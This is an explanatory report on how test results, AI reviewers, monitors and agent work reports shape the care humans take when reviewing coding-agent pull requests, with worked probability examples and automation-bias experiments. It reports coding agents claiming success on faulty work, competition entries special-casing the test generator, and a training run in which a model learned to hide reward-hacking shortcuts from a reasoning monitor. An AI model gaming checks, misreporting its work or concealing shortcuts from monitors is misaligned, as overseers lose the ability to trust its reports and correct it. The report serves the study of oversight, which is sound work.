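# How test results, monitors and audit reports affect the care people take when reviewing AI-generated work

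## What reviewers are shown and what vigilance means

In code review, a second person reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. On GitHub and similar platforms, the author submits the change as a pull request, a page that shows the edited lines alongside a description, a discussion and the results of automatic checks. The reviewer then approves the change or sends it back. More and more of these changes come from coding agents, programs built on a language model that take a task in plain language, edit the files, run commands and submit the result. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) draws its sample from a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five such agents.

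The person who approves an agent's change did not write it and often did not watch the agent make it, so they rely heavily on the evidence that comes with it. A verification output is anything a reviewer sees as evidence about the work, and a clean result is a verification output that reports no problem. A clean result may lead people to look less closely, or in the wrong places, and so miss faults that the checks could never have caught. One proposed remedy is a gap disclosure, a specific statement of what nobody checked or what the checks could not establish.

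### One pull request, from edit to approval

Suppose a coding agent opens an ordinary pull request that adds a function to a billing program. The function should work out what a member owes. Approved charges add to the balance, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't affect it. The code's only mistake is that it ignores refunds instead of subtracting them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted this mistake in an experiment on how people oversee coding agents.

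The compiler, or in some languages a type checker, checks the code first. A clean compile means that the code is well formed and its parts fit together, but not that it computes the right result, so code that wrongly ignores refunds can still compile.

A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected answer for the inputs in that test. Dissanayake and colleagues note that even a sensible test with cancelled charges would miss the mistake, while a test with an approved charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, since the balance should be zero. A silent defect is a fault that the checks shown to the reviewer do not reveal. Professionally built test sets can miss faults too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revises a benchmark that grades coding agents by running tests. For the revision, an AI auditor searched the original 731 tasks for six kinds of flaw, including changed behaviour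 that no graded test covers, and flagged 161 tasks across all six kinds.

Who wrote the tests also matters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work can easily write a test that expects the wrong balance. A check is independent when its mistakes are uncorrelated with those of whoever produced the work.

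Coverage is the share of the code that the tests executed. A figure of 100% means the tests ran every line, but it does not show whether any of them checked the result against the right answer. Coverage is particularly poor at revealing the billing mistake, because the line that should subtract the refund is missing, and a coverage tool can only report on lines that exist.

Static analysis scans code for patterns known to cause trouble, without running it. A clean scan means that none of the scanner's rules matched, so the code may still have faults that no rule describes. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives the example of a function that tries to save data, catches the error if the save fails, and returns the status "ok" either way. A general-purpose scanner can pass this code because it is valid in form. The fault appears only when a save fails.

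Many teams now add an AI reviewer, a second model that reads the change and comments on it. If it makes no comments, the change may still contain problems that it missed or classed as not worth raising. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a trial on AI-written scientific code with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the 65 defects, and without the AI reviewer most got through. But in a comparison of eight models, the three that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes, 113 rejections in all. All 113 were for inadequate tests, and most were based on real weaknesses. So an AI reviewer's objection may be correct even when the code has no defect.

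A monitor is a program, often another language model, that examines the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and sometimes its written reasoning. A clean verdict means that the monitor found no sign of the misconduct it looks for, such as tampering with tests. The code may still be wrong, for example because the agent made an honest mistake about refunds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates two questions about any automatic verifier: whether it ran properly on this version of the work, and whether it can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. Even a monitor with excellent judgement doesn't help the reviewer if it examined an earlier version.

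The agent also writes a work report, which says what it changed, ran and verified. The report shows only that the agent claims to have done these things. It may not have done them, or they may have had no bearing on the task. "All tests pass" can be true of the faulty billing function. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares 300 accepted submissions by coding agents with 300 "silent misses". A passing final test run was no less common among the misses (odds ratio 1.33, interval 0.91 to 1.98). In 184 of the misses, the agent had ended on a passing run and claimed success. In 93 of those, the passing run used the repository's own test suite, so weak tests written by the agent cannot explain all of them. Jarmak would let a self-report mark work only as ready for verification, and would require evidence observed by something other than the agent before the work counts as complete.

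The final step is approval, which may only appear to come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, documents approvals submitted under a person's credentials and coding agents acting through people's accounts. Tools also differ on approval. Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly all of the company's internal pull requests but do not approve them, whereas GitHub's review agent can approve pull requests. In public repositories, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review were reviewed only by agents, and 8.08% only by humans. These figures count only recorded activity, so they exclude a maintainer who reads every line but leaves no comment.

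### Four states of a check

A check can pass, fail, run without determining the answer, or not run. Only a pass is evidence in the code's favour, yet interfaces often give the same green mark to other outcomes.

According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not stop a pull request from merging, even if the repository requires that check. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* adds that when a job fails, GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it, and those skipped jobs may not block the merge.

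| What happened | What GitHub can show | Does a required check block the merge? |
|---|---|---|
| The check ran and passed | Success | No |
| The check ran and failed | Failure | Yes |
| The check did not run | "Success" if a condition skipped the job; "Pending" if a filter skipped the whole workflow | No for the job; yes for the workflow |
| The check ran and could not determine the answer | Neutral, or timed out | No for neutral; usually yes for a timeout |

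Suppose the billing project has refund tests that need a test database, and the job that builds the database fails. The refund tests never run. If they are the only tests the project requires, they may still be reported as a success and the pull request allowed to merge, even though no other check would have caught the mistake. Reporting skipped tests as a success is a design choice. CircleCI, a company that runs such checks, had planned to do the same, but announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would not report skipped jobs at all, so that a required check must run before anyone can merge.

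Researchers who classify evidence have needed more states than pass and fail. Parris adds a separate UNKNOWN state. Dautovi and Wu use "unverified" when a model claimed that evidence existed but cited nothing that was in the pull request, and "not applicable" when a kind of check has no bearing on the change. They also warn that missing evidence doesn't prove a check was skipped, since someone may have done it and recorded it elsewhere. People also find it hard to sort pull requests this way. Dautovi and Wu's two human raters agreed only weakly on 25 pull requests (a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

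### Scrutiny and vigilance

Scrutiny is the observable effort a reviewer makes to find faults in the work by reading, running or questioning it. Vigilance is the readiness to notice a fault that nothing has pointed out. The word came into psychology through Norman Mackworth, whom the British Air Force commissioned in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical stimuli, and stresses that it is a state of mind that researchers infer from behaviour. In code review, a natural measure of vigilance is the number of faults a person finds that nothing had pointed out.

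Other measures, such as time spent, number of comments and confidence, are easier to collect but can mislead, because a reviewer who misses a fault can score higher on them than one who finds it. For example, one reviewer of the billing function might spend twelve minutes on it, leave nine comments about variable names, rerun the example that came with the task and feel certain that all is well, yet miss the fault. Another might spend five minutes and write no comments, but enter a charge of 20 and a refund of 20, see a balance of 20 instead of 0 and send the change back.

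In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. Of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check in 65 and fixed the defect in 28. In five tasks, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. Of the 43 confidence ratings that went with an unresolved defect, 34 were a 4 or a 5 out of 5. How much people typed did not separate success from failure, but they took an average of 10.8 minutes where they recognised the defect and 5.8 where they missed it. That gap is hard to interpret, because a longer look may find more faults, and a person who has found a fault also needs time to repair it.

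Even the number of faults found needs a companion figure. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a detection rate mixes two things, how well a person can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates them. Let H be the share of faulty changes that a reviewer flags, F the share of sound changes that the same reviewer flags by mistake, and z the function that turns a proportion into a score on the standard normal curve. Then

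sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a reviewer who sees no check results flags 60% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5. When the reviewer sees clean results, the share of faulty changes flagged drops to 40%. If false alarms also drop to 4%, d′ is still about 1.5 and c has doubled, so the reviewer can tell good code from bad as well as before but is less willing to object. If false alarms instead rise to 22%, c is unchanged and d′ has fallen to about 0.5, so the reviewer has become worse at telling good code from bad. The distinction matters because being less willing to object may be reasonable, depending on how often code with a clean result is faulty. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only if they also count objections to sound code.

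### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias and complacency are older terms for what may go wrong when a person uses an automated aid. Automation bias is using the aid's output in place of one's own search and judgement. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) divides the resulting errors into omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, where the person follows a wrong alert. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. The definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* also requires that the inadequate monitoring lead to a performance failure.

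A reviewer who sees green tests and approves the billing function without thinking about refunds shows automation bias. A reviewer who has stopped opening the logs to check whether the tests ran at all is complacent if the system skips jobs every week, but the same habit would be sensible if the system almost never skipped one. Automation bias can occur even when people look at the contradicting evidence. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people followed bad advice after viewing all the information that contradicted it.

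Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, gives attention the central role in both. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* is more directly relevant to clean results. It says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### The three conditions an experiment has to compare

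To test whether clean results lower vigilance, and whether disclosure helps, an experiment has to give comparable reviewers the same faulty work under three conditions: no verification output, a clean result alone, and a clean result plus a gap disclosure. Few teams would review code without any output, but that condition is needed to tell whether the clean result did any harm. Suppose reviewers find 30% of silent defects with a clean result alone and 45% with a disclosure added, so the disclosure helped. If they find 60% with no output, the clean result halved their detection rate and the disclosure recovered only part of the loss. If they find 30%, the clean result had no effect and the disclosure was a useful hint. If they find 15%, the clean result also helped, perhaps by freeing time for harder questions.

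In the disclosure condition, some of the planted faults have to lie outside the gap named in the notice. If the notice reads "no test covers refunds" and the reviewer then finds the refund mistake, the notice pointed the reviewer to it, so the find is not evidence of vigilance.

Lyell and colleagues show how much a condition without the aid can add. They had 120 medical students prescribe medicines in simulated cases, each with one genuine prescribing error. With no decision aid the students missed the error in 49.1% of cases. When the aid correctly warned of it they missed 8.3%, and when the aid failed to warn they missed 77.8%. Without the 49.1% one could say only that people do better with a good aid than with a bad one. With it, the silence of a faulty aid looks worse than having no aid at all. (The same numbers also argue against switching the aid off. Simple arithmetic on them gives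 fewer missed errors overall than no aid, provided the aid catches more than about 41% of errors.)

Two other differences between the cases may have affected the comparison. When the aid missed the real error, it also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, which may have drawn students' attention away from the error. In the cases without an aid, the researchers told students that nothing was checking for errors and advised them to use the drug reference, which could by itself have made them more vigilant.

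Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparable condition. Every task in their study came with automatic checks, and they told all participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality, without naming any particular gap. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, but it is unknown how many they would have resolved without the checks.

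## How much a clean result proves

A reviewer who reads less carefully after a clean result may be making a mistake, or may be using time sensibly. The case for reading less rests on three premises:

1. A clean result makes a fault less likely.
2. Reading takes time that the reviewer could spend on something else.
3. The less likely a fault is, the less a careful reading is worth.

If all three hold, a reviewer should put less effort into work with a clean result than into the same work without one. Some version of this must be right, since nobody reads every line of every library their program uses. How much less to read depends on numbers that reviewers seldom have.

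### From a green mark to a probability

In this invented example, a team receives 1,000 patches (proposed code changes), of which 200 are faulty. Its tests pass 98% of the correct patches and 40% of the faulty ones. In a second case, the agent that wrote each patch also wrote the tests for it and carried its misunderstandings into them, so 85% of the faulty patches pass.

| | Independent tests | The agent's own tests |
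|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that pass, out of 800 | 784 | 784 |
| Faulty patches that pass, out of 200 | 80 | 170 |
| Chance that a passing patch is faulty | 80 / 864, about 9% | 170 / 954, about 18% |

Before any test ran, the chance of a fault was 20%. A pass on the independent tests cuts that chance by more than half, but a pass on the agent's own tests barely changes it, even though the reviewer sees the same green mark in both cases.

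The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × (share of faulty work that passes ÷ share of correct work that passes)

The ratio in brackets is 0.41 for the independent tests and 0.87 for the agent's own tests. A ratio of 1 would mean the pass gave no information.

How likely the work was to be correct before the check matters just as much. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents' checks of their own first complete solutions to a set of command-line tasks with the official grader's verdicts. The agents checked their work almost every time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases. But the checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of the solutions with no reported error were correct.

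A solution with a clean result still had about a 48% chance of being wrong, in large part because the tasks were difficult. Judging by the averages, roughly two thirds of the first solutions were wrong. If only 20% had been wrong, the same checks would leave about a 10% chance of a wrong solution after a clean result.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied code closer to ordinary pull requests. Coding agents had written the patches for Django, a widely used web framework, and all of them had passed a benchmark's tests. A stronger set of tests rejected 1,162 of the 6,973 patches, or 16.7%. The true share of faulty patches may be lower, because some of the stronger tests are too strict. In a sample of 55 patches that the researchers counted as wrong, a model judged that 32 had failed over behaviour that may not have been part of the original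 request.

A clean result nearly always lowers the chance of a fault, so the first premise holds. But the reduction can be more than half or almost nothing, and reviewers can't tell which from the result alone.

### What a reading has to be worth

Reading almost certainly takes a lot of time and effort. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a media company for software managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in that answer, but the complaint is fairly common elsewhere.

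To turn cost into a decision, let p be the chance that the patch is faulty, d the share of faults that a careful reading finds, L the loss if a fault gets through, and C the cost of the reading. Reading pays when

p × d × L > C

Continuing with invented figures, suppose a careful reading costs $80 of an engineer's time and finds 60% of faults, and a fault that gets through costs $1,000. The reading saves $56 on average after a pass on independent tests, so it isn't worth doing, but it saves $107 after a pass on the agent's own tests, so it is.

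With these figures, whether the tests are independent affects the decision only when the loss from a fault is between about $750 and $1,440. Below that range the reviewer should skip the reading either way, and above it the reviewer should read either way. If a wrong balance in the billing program could cost $10,000, a reading saves about $556 even after independent tests have passed, so the reviewer should still do it.

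In practice a reviewer also chooses how long to read. Suppose every ten minutes of reading catches half of the faults still in the code. The value of the next minute is then proportional to p × 2^(−t/10), where t is the minutes already spent, so halving p reduces that value as much as ten more minutes of reading would. On these assumptions, a pass on the independent tests justifies cutting about eleven minutes from the reading, and a pass on the agent's own tests justifies cutting less than two. A patch that warranted forty minutes of reading without any tests still warrants twenty-nine after passing the independent tests, so the rational response to good evidence can be a fairly small cut.

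The third premise also assumes that d and L stay the same while p falls, but they may change. Tests tend to catch obvious faults, such as crashes, while a wrong balance can go unnoticed for months. If a clean result halves the chance of a fault but the remaining faults do twice as much damage, a careful reading is worth as much as before.

Most reviewers couldn't do this arithmetic with real figures. To know how often faulty code gets past a check, a team has to record the faults found later. Only 22% of the respondents in Kerner's account said their organisations track defects that reach production. Without that record, a team can easily treat a pass from weak tests like a pass from strong ones.

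### Two checks with one blind spot

Adding an AI reviewer as another check helps very little if the reviewer misunderstands something, such as how refunds should work, in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. Wang and colleagues raised a similar worry about agents that write their own tests. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

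To measure what one AI reviewer adds, Shen and colleagues gave 90 of the Django patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the repository and run its own tests. The wrong patches were ordinary agent mistakes that had already passed the benchmark's tests, so they were silent defects in the strict sense. The reviewer accepted 67% of the wrong patches on the low-effort setting and 45% on the high-effort setting. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches on either setting.

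If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, 12.5% of those approved at low effort will be wrong, and 8.8% of those approved at high effort. High effort costs about 12 cents a review and is a real improvement, but roughly one in eleven of the patches it approves is still wrong. Some low-effort approvals involved hardly any checking. The model accepted 18 patches, 6 of them wrong, without using its reasoning step.

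What would a second approval add? If another reviewer had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, a second approval would take the risk from 8.8% to about 4%. But when Shen and colleagues ran the same model again on 20 of the patches, it did not change a single verdict. A second green mark from that reviewer would have been almost worthless as evidence. (Twenty patches is a small sample, and the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.)

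A review by a different model may catch more errors than a second review by the model that wrote the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's top model found 56.7%. The gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from its independence, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the other model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

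Small experiments by Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, show why changing vendors helps only sometimes. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude found textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. Bugs that broke a specialist convention were harder to find. One function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Claude missed the bug in all five runs and gave the swapped values as the official rule, while Google's Gemini caught it in all five. Another function broke a medical coding rule about which codes can be a patient's principal diagnosis. Four reviewing tools built on models from three developers each checked it five times, and none found the bug.

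An AI reviewer from a second vendor would have caught the fuel-rule bug, but a team could have collected twenty approvals on the diagnosis rule and learned nothing, because the tools all lacked the same knowledge. Tests based on the written rules caught every bug, but the comparison is unfair to the AI reviewers because the tests targeted bugs whose location was already known.

Checks can also share a mistake when one feeds the other. Many pipelines give a scanner's output to a language model and ask for a verdict. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when that output is false. They gave language models C and C++ functions to audit for security holes, along with notes on which safety checks guarded each risky operation. They fabricated some of the notes, reporting either that a missing check was present or that a present check was missing.

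The false assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. They mostly did not search when told the code was safe. If a scanner wrongly clears a function and an AI reviewer then approves it, the pull request shows two clean results that both rest on the scanner's error.

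Rewording the instructions did not reliably help. Checking each of the scanner's claims in a separate step, then showing the auditing model which ones had failed, regained 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been chance. The result also matters for human review. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, but this practice gives the human nothing to verify when the tool flags nothing.

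### Tests that sample and proofs that cover

Even an honest, independent check covers only part of what can go wrong. A competition in the summer of 2026 showed how little a fixed set of tests can establish. The entrants, many of them using coding agents, wrote fast GPU programs that split a matrix into two simpler factors. The winning program ran 107 times faster than the standard routine, and the top five passed all the organisers' accuracy tests.

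Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, then ran those five programs on 1,050 further cases, using the organisers' input generator and the same pass mark. All five had earned the same perfect score, but on the new cases the winning program failed 155, the fourth-placed program failed 3 and the fifth-placed program failed 357. The slow standard routine passed every case, so the new inputs were not unreasonably hard.

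A formal proof can close this gap. It is a chain of logical steps, checked by a computer, that shows a program has some stated property for every input in a stated range. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

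The exact claim matters more than the word "proved". According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The project converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. The project also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

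For memory errors within that range, the proof is far stronger evidence than any number of passing tests, and a reviewer could reasonably stop looking for them there. It guarantees nothing about larger inputs or parts of a library that the fuzz test never calls, and it applies only to code compiled for RISC-V processors. More importantly, a program can be free of crashes and still be wrong. The billing function that ignores refunds would meet this standard, because leaving out a subtraction doesn't cause a memory error.

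Proofs can also cover correct behaviour if someone has written down what that is. OpenNET notes that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard. Most billing programs have no comparable standard, only a ticket and someone's memory of a meeting. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at the verification firm Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof establishes only that a model of the program meets its specification. As AI makes proofs easy to produce, they write, the hard part becomes choosing what to specify.

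A clean result also depends on the software that produces it. Some verifiers translate the program into logical queries instead of checking a proof directly, and accept the program if another program, called a solver, reports that no counterexample exists. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers that could lead them to accept something false. Such errors are probably a minor worry compared with a specification that omits refunds. Philipp's own system lists, with every verdict, what must still be trusted, down to the programs that read the input files. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026), a self-described enthusiast, still takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for such different things.

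### When the work adapts to the check

The calculations so far assume that faulty work passes the check at a fixed rate. That rate is no longer fixed once someone tries to get past the check or a training process rewards passing it.

Fountoulakis and colleagues found, for example, that four of the five leading matrix programs contained code that detected the patterns produced by the organisers' generator and handled them as special cases. When one entry detected a certain kind of matrix, it processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. Entrants could also submit as often as they liked, and one described making more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks with a coding agent.

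Repeated attempts alone can make a passing result much weaker evidence, even when the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because the reviewer sees only the last run. In the invented example from earlier, 40% of faulty patches pass the tests. If agents that have misunderstood the task keep submitting new faulty versions, each with a 40% chance of passing, 92% of them will get a patch through within five tries. The chance that a passing patch is faulty then rises to about 19%, nearly what it was before any testing.

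The same thing can happen to a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that penalised a model for what it wrote about reward hacking in that reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the key figures from Google's report. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change.

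To see how this affects a clean verdict, suppose a monitor flags every shortcut the model mentions and never flags an honest run. Suppose also that 20% of runs contain a shortcut at the start, a made-up figure, and that this share then rises by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a shortcut | 20% | 25.2% |
| Runs the monitor flags | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| Clean verdicts that hide a shortcut | 2.7% | 10.9% |

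There are more shortcuts, and work the monitor passes is four times as likely to contain one, but a team that watched only the number of alarms would conclude that behaviour had improved slightly. A reviewer who relies on a monitor's verdict therefore needs to know whether anyone trained the model against that monitor, and pull requests don't normally include that information.

### When a tool helps even though people look less

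A checking tool may be worth having even if people relax after a clean result, because it catches faults itself. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this case for AI safety checks in laboratories. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI system independently notices 60%, adding even this mediocre system cuts the share of hazards missed from 20% to 8% (0.2 × 0.4).

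The multiplication assumes that the two make their mistakes independently and that the person stays as alert as before. Radpour acknowledges that complacency could reduce the gain. The condition that allows for it is

m × h′ < h

where m is the share of faults that the tool misses, h′ is the share of those that the human then misses too, and h is the share that a human with no tool would miss. It assumes that somebody fixes whatever the tool catches. That isn't guaranteed: the agents that Luo and colleagues studied managed to repair only about half of the errors they had correctly detected.

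With Radpour's figures, h is 20% and m is 40%, so the tool helps as long as h′ stays below 50%. If the reviewer relaxes and h′ rises from 20% to 35%, the pair misses 14% of faults, which is still less than the 20% the reviewer would miss without the tool. If h′ rises to 60%, the pair misses 24%, which is worse than having no tool.

A weaker check leaves far less room for the reviewer to relax. For tests that miss 85% of faults, like the agent's own tests in the earlier example, h′ has to stay below about 24%. The reviewer whose h′ rose to 35% still came out ahead with the better tool, but with these tests would miss 30% of all faults. Checks that share the author's mistakes therefore leave the least room for a drop in vigilance, even though they display the same green mark as the others.

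The result also changes if the faults that a tool misses are harder for people to see, which seems likely. An unaided reviewer who misses 20% of all faults might miss 45% of the ones that get past the tool and only about 3% of the ones the tool would have caught. The tool then mostly finds faults that the reviewer would have found anyway. Even if the reviewer stays just as careful, the two together miss 0.4 × 0.45 = 18% of faults, not 8%. The break-even point is still 50%, but h′ now starts at 45%, so a slight drop in care is enough to make them miss more faults together than the reviewer would alone.

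In a study that plants only silent defects, m is 1 for those faults, so the condition reduces to h′ < h. Such a study can show that a clean result makes people miss more of the faults the tool missed. Whether the team is worse off overall also depends on how many other faults the tool would have stopped.

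## How people monitor a system that reports no problem

Experiments in aviation, medicine and manufacturing, most of them done long before coding agents existed, have compared people whose tool missed a fault with people who had no tool. The people with the tool missed more of those faults. It is less clear why, or whether they were doing anything wrong.

### Alarms and silence

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance means not acting when it raises none. A programmer who repairs the code after a test fails is complying with the test, and a reviewer who approves a change because every test passed is relying on it.

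People can rely heavily on a system when it reports no problem, even if they rarely comply with its alarms. If a team's tests often fail at random, for example, its programmers may learn to rerun a failed test without reading the error, yet still stop checking once the tests pass. A clean result contains no alarm to comply with, so it affects a reviewer through reliance, which can't be measured by studying how people respond to warnings.

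Misplaced compliance leads to commission errors, and misplaced reliance leads to omission errors. Commission errors are easy to see because someone takes an action. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, and then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

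An omission error leaves no such trace, because the person does nothing and might have done nothing without the aid as well.

### Six events the aid did not announce

In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of people working with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when the plane passed a waypoint on a map or when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the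 map were always right.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 41% of those six, compared with 3% for students without it. The information was on the screen for both groups, and a gauge stayed in the red for up to ten seconds.

The 3% makes the unaided students look better than they were, because on these six events the researchers counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they counted only correct responses, and the unaided students got about 72 (82%) right. Comparing the two groups on the six events is still fair, because the researchers scored both the same way.

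The aid also improved overall performance. Aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for unaided students, so anyone who judged the aid by that total would have kept it and missed the omission errors. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment showed a similar pattern.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their misses. They had heard and believed the warning that it could miss events, but they still missed two in five of the events it did not announce.

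### Attention that goes elsewhere

One explanation is that people with an aid turn their attention to other work. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments with 40 people in all, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the first experiment.

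In that experiment, 24 adults did three jobs at once on a simulated flight display: they tracked a target by hand, managed fuel by hand, and supervised a program that watched four meters for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the program detected one, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault. When the program missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted. The green light during a missed fault closely resembles a green mark on faulty code.

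For half the participants, the program's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every block. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups had detected faults well in practice sessions without the program, and they performed about equally when they first used it. From the second block onward, people with the constant program caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed than people with the varying program did. After the fourth block, the varying group was catching more than 80% of these faults, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low.

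The steady program's reliability made no clear difference. People whose program missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better than people whose program missed two. With about six people in each subgroup, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but probably not a large one. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed view of a machine early on and a steady record gives them no reason to revise it. If they are right, people tend to neglect monitoring a consistent tool even when its performance is mediocre.

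This experiment shows that the pattern of a tool's past behaviour changes how well people watch it. It doesn't measure how much the program itself worsened people's performance, because no group did all three jobs without automation.

In the second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants nothing to do except supervise the program. Participants then detected its failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was steady. People neglected the program only when other tasks competed for their attention. The researchers had encouraged some of this neglect in the first experiment by telling participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the meters were now automated, although participants also had to catch anything the program missed.

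The other tasks didn't go better, though they should have if people had moved their attention to them. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in tracking or fuel management between the people with the steady program and those with the changing one. In Skitka's experiment, too, the students with an aid tracked the target no better than those without. Extra attention may not improve that sort of task much, or people may not have used some of the attention they took off the gauges for either task.

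People in these experiments neglected monitoring when they had other tasks to do, as code reviewers nearly always have. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review of the experiments, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Effort when something else shares the job

People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. An automated aid might have the same effect as a colleague, because it takes over part of the responsibility for noticing problems.

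Some of the students' answers fit this. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also tended to miss more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44 among 39 people). But they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so people who had missed many events may have answered that way to explain their misses to themselves. The two groups also reported equal effort, so if the aided students had made less effort, they either did not notice or did not say so.

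A follow-up experiment tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, all with the imperfect aid. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring, although the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, about 31%, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals.

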